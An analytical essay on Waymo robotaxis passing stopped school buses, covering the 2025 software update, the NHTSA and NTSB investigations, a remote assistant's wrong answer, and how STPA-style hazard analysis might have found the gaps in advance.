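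After an accident, people can usually describe the failure as belonging to either the component or the whole system, so it is more useful to ask where engineers would have had to look to find the gap beforehand. They needed Leveson's approach if they could have found it only by examining several parts together, but not if examining one part would have been enough.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

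All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm (a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus). On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

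Better evidence comes from Austin, Texas, where the school district installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By November 20, the district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars.

Waymo explained one cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In a software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, Waymo changed how it predicts what other road users intend. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

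A better requirement would have prevented this failure. The law already required cars to stay stopped for a school bus, so Waymo could have specified beforehand that staying stopped takes priority over getting out of the bus's way. The eventual fix did essentially that. More testing would probably have revealed the problem too, because Waymo's monitoring caught a case on September 22, soon after the wide release. The failure didn't depend on anyone using or supervising the car.

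This case supports Leveson more than the opposing view, because the danger came from combining the features for priority vehicles with the new prediction method. The features had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour, so engineers who examined them alone would have had little reason to worry. Engineers who examined only the new prediction method might have found it more accurate overall. The opposing view is right that one sentence was enough to describe the missing requirement, but engineers would have had to consider both parts to think of it. This assessment could change if the new predictions were plainly wrong about school buses, which would make the prediction software itself faulty. Waymo did not say whether they were.

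This explanation may not cover every incident. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, all between September 25 and November 14, fewer than the 19 violations Austin alone had documented. The district's count went back to the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* (2025). Any violation before September 22 would predate the first case Waymo attributes to this cause. The district's transportation director also said that some cars hadn't stopped at all, whereas Waymo described cars that stopped or slowed and then drove on.

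### Incidents after the update

Waymo installed the fix on all affected cars between November 5 and November 17. On November 20, the district's lawyer complained that five more violations had occurred since Waymo's November 5 letter about the update. Some of the cars involved may still have had the old software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo refused and that the district had counted a 20th citation by December 1.

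On December 10, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The vehicles already had the new software, so the recall did not change how they drove. By mid-January, the district's count had reached 24.

By this time, Waymo had a clear requirement, so the lack of one can't easily explain the later incidents. It is less clear whether more testing would have revealed the failures. Waymo reported that it had validated the update before releasing it. In early December, it also tested two cars with seven school buses for four hours in a district parking lot. If each run took five minutes and both cars were in constant use, that would be about 96 runs. If the cars failed at one school bus in 1,000, there would be a 91 percent chance of seeing no failures in those runs. The parking lot also had none of the traffic found around a school bus on the road. After these tests, the transportation director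 said, there were "another two or three violations".

Waymo's safety chief said in January that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week, according to Education Week (2026), so even a few violations a month could be a low rate. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying school bus laws, but noted that Waymo considered them better from the start. To settle this, researchers would need to know how often human drivers and Waymo cars each encounter a stopped school bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the regulator NHTSA asked Waymo for the figures on its own cars.

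Koopman also points out that if the behaviour was new in the autumn of 2025, Waymo's earlier miles did not predict how safe its cars would be around school buses. Waymo's recall report confirms that at least part of the behaviour was new, so the company's good overall crash record is not enough to show how safe the cars were around school buses.

### The wrong answer on January 12

Remote assistants can answer questions from Waymo's cars or give them guidance. Early in 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo writes that it checks assistants' driving records and tests them for colour blindness and spatial recognition.

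NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12. A school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane between it and the Waymo car.

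A Waymo car's software sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus, and then the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. There was no crash. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and the published account doesn't explain why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

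A better requirement could have prevented this failure by specifying what else the car must check before it acts on a "No". Waymo had good reason to consider such a requirement, because NHTSA had asked it on December 3 what role remote assistance played around stopped school buses. Waymo could also have tested the assistants by showing them recorded scenes and counting their mistakes, although a small test would miss rare mistakes. This failure required a person, since the car drove on after the assistant's answer. Nobody has published how many of the other incidents involved an assistant.

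On the opposing view, this was an ordinary failure of one component, a person. But anyone who answers such questions all day will occasionally get one wrong, and five human drivers passed the same bus that morning. If a one-word answer determines whether a stopped car moves, the assistant has a good deal of control in practice, although Waymo stresses that assistants advise its cars and do not control them. An assistant who expects the car to make its own check may also answer less carefully.

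After US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven driverless vehicle companies, all of them claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. According to Markey's office (2026), the incident in Austin casts doubt on this claim. Rejecting such advice is difficult because a car needs some evidence that the advice is wrong, and it presumably requests help when it can't resolve the question by itself.

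### NHTSA's recall query

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query will examine whether the recall fixed the problem and what caused the later incidents. Opening it does not establish that the fix failed or identify a cause. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

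Without that number, "most" is hard to interpret, because the period after the update was much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two school months before the update and 25 in the nine school months after it. Most of the incidents would have come after the update, even though the update had cut the rate from ten a month to fewer than three.

Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations for passing school buses since March. It also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed discussion of how recalls should work for software that companies keep updating, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. If the statement about citations is correct, it is encouraging, particularly for Austin, where every school bus has cameras. It is weaker evidence for places like Atlanta, where,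 Koopman notes, reports depend on someone seeing the violation. The period since March also includes the summer holidays.

### Analysing the remote-assistance step in advance

Leveson's method for finding dangerous interactions, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), begins with a hazard, in this case a car moving past a school bus whose stop arm is out. Leveson judges hazards by the worst surrounding conditions, such as a child stepping into the road, so the January 12 incident counts as a hazard even though nobody was hurt.

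The analysts then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. The car's software controls the brakes and steering. The assistant influences the software by answering its questions, and gets information about the scene only from the car. The analysts consider how each control action could be wrong, using four types of error that Dobbe lists. The table applies these types to the assistant's answer and gives a possible safeguard for each.

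| Type of error | Example | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | The assistant answers "No" while the stop arm is out | A second assistant has to agree before the car moves |
| Missing action | Nobody answers | The car stays where it is |
| Wrong timing | "No" was correct when the assistant looked, but the red lights have since come on | The answer expires after a few seconds, or as soon as the lights change |
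| Action applied for too long | The car applies a correct "No" about one bus to another bus behind it | Each answer applies to one bus only |

Next, analysts ask what could cause each error. According to Leveson, accidents often happen because a controller, whether a person or a program, has the wrong picture of the situation. An assistant might answer "No" because passing traffic hid the stop arm, or because a still image showed the flashing lights between flashes. The assistant might also see other drivers pass the bus and conclude that it wasn't picking anyone up, or take "active signals" to mean turn signals. There is no public evidence that any of these happened in Austin, but analysts could have listed them all before Waymo used the question on a public road.

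The analysis also helps engineers compare the harm from a wrong "Yes", which delays the car, with the harm from a wrong "No", which could kill a child. Suppose assistants answer 1,000 such questions a week, 100 of them about school buses with active signals, and get 2 percent wrong. They would send two cars a week past a stop arm and keep 18 waiting unnecessarily. If two assistants had to agree before a car could move, and their mistakes were independent, a car would wrongly pass a bus only about once in 25 weeks, while unnecessary waits would rise to about 36 a week. But if half of the mistakes came from pictures that would mislead anyone, about one car a week would still pass a bus illegally, and improving the pictures would help more than adding a third assistant.

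Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method specifically for analysing risks when people work with AI systems. Analysts diagram what the person and the machine each observe, decide and do, and mark every point where information passes between them. At each point, they work through a standard list of possible failures, adapted to the application, and trace each failure's causes and effects through the diagram.

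One standard question is how the system handles information that deserves different levels of confidence. In the school bus case, analysts would ask whether an assistant can answer "I can't tell", and whether the car treats a hesitant "No" the same way as a confident one. Another question is whether people use the system as its designers intended. An assistant may think the answer will only help the car identify an object, when the car will treat it as permission to go.

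Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented airport where an AI system recommends the order in which planes should land. A controller who can't understand a recommendation in time may follow it blindly or learn to ignore the system. Testing the accuracy of the recommendations wouldn't reveal either reaction, and the two need different remedies.

STPA can also cover organisations. In Austin, the school district could see the violations on its cameras but had no power to take Waymo's cars off the road during school hours. Waymo had that power but declined to use it. Koopman lists other measures Waymo could have taken, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking software to avoid school buses. An analysis done in advance could have led Waymo and the district to agree on how many violations would trigger such a measure.

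### What the analysis would miss

These methods show how a failure could happen, but not how often it will. The error rates in the example about assistants are invented, and Waymo would have to measure the real ones. Analysts also have to think of each possibility themselves. Larwood and colleagues acknowledge that their list is not exhaustive and that they have no fixed procedure for tracing failures through a system.

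Learned components add a further difficulty. Analysts could have listed the danger that a car might wrongly calculate that it was blocking a school bus, but they could not have predicted from a diagram that the August release would cause this. The release changed how the software made predictions, not which parts exchanged information, so a diagram from before August would probably still have looked correct. Waymo would have needed to test the new release against the dangers on the analysts' list.

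The weak point in the remote-assistance step is also much easier to find after reading the NTSB's account. Larwood and colleagues' airport example was inspired by a real incident too, so it doesn't show how well their method works on failures that haven't happened yet. A fairer test would have analysts list a system's possible failures before its release, then count how many of the later failures were on the list. It would also have to record the list's length, because engineers can't guard against thousands of possible failures equally well.
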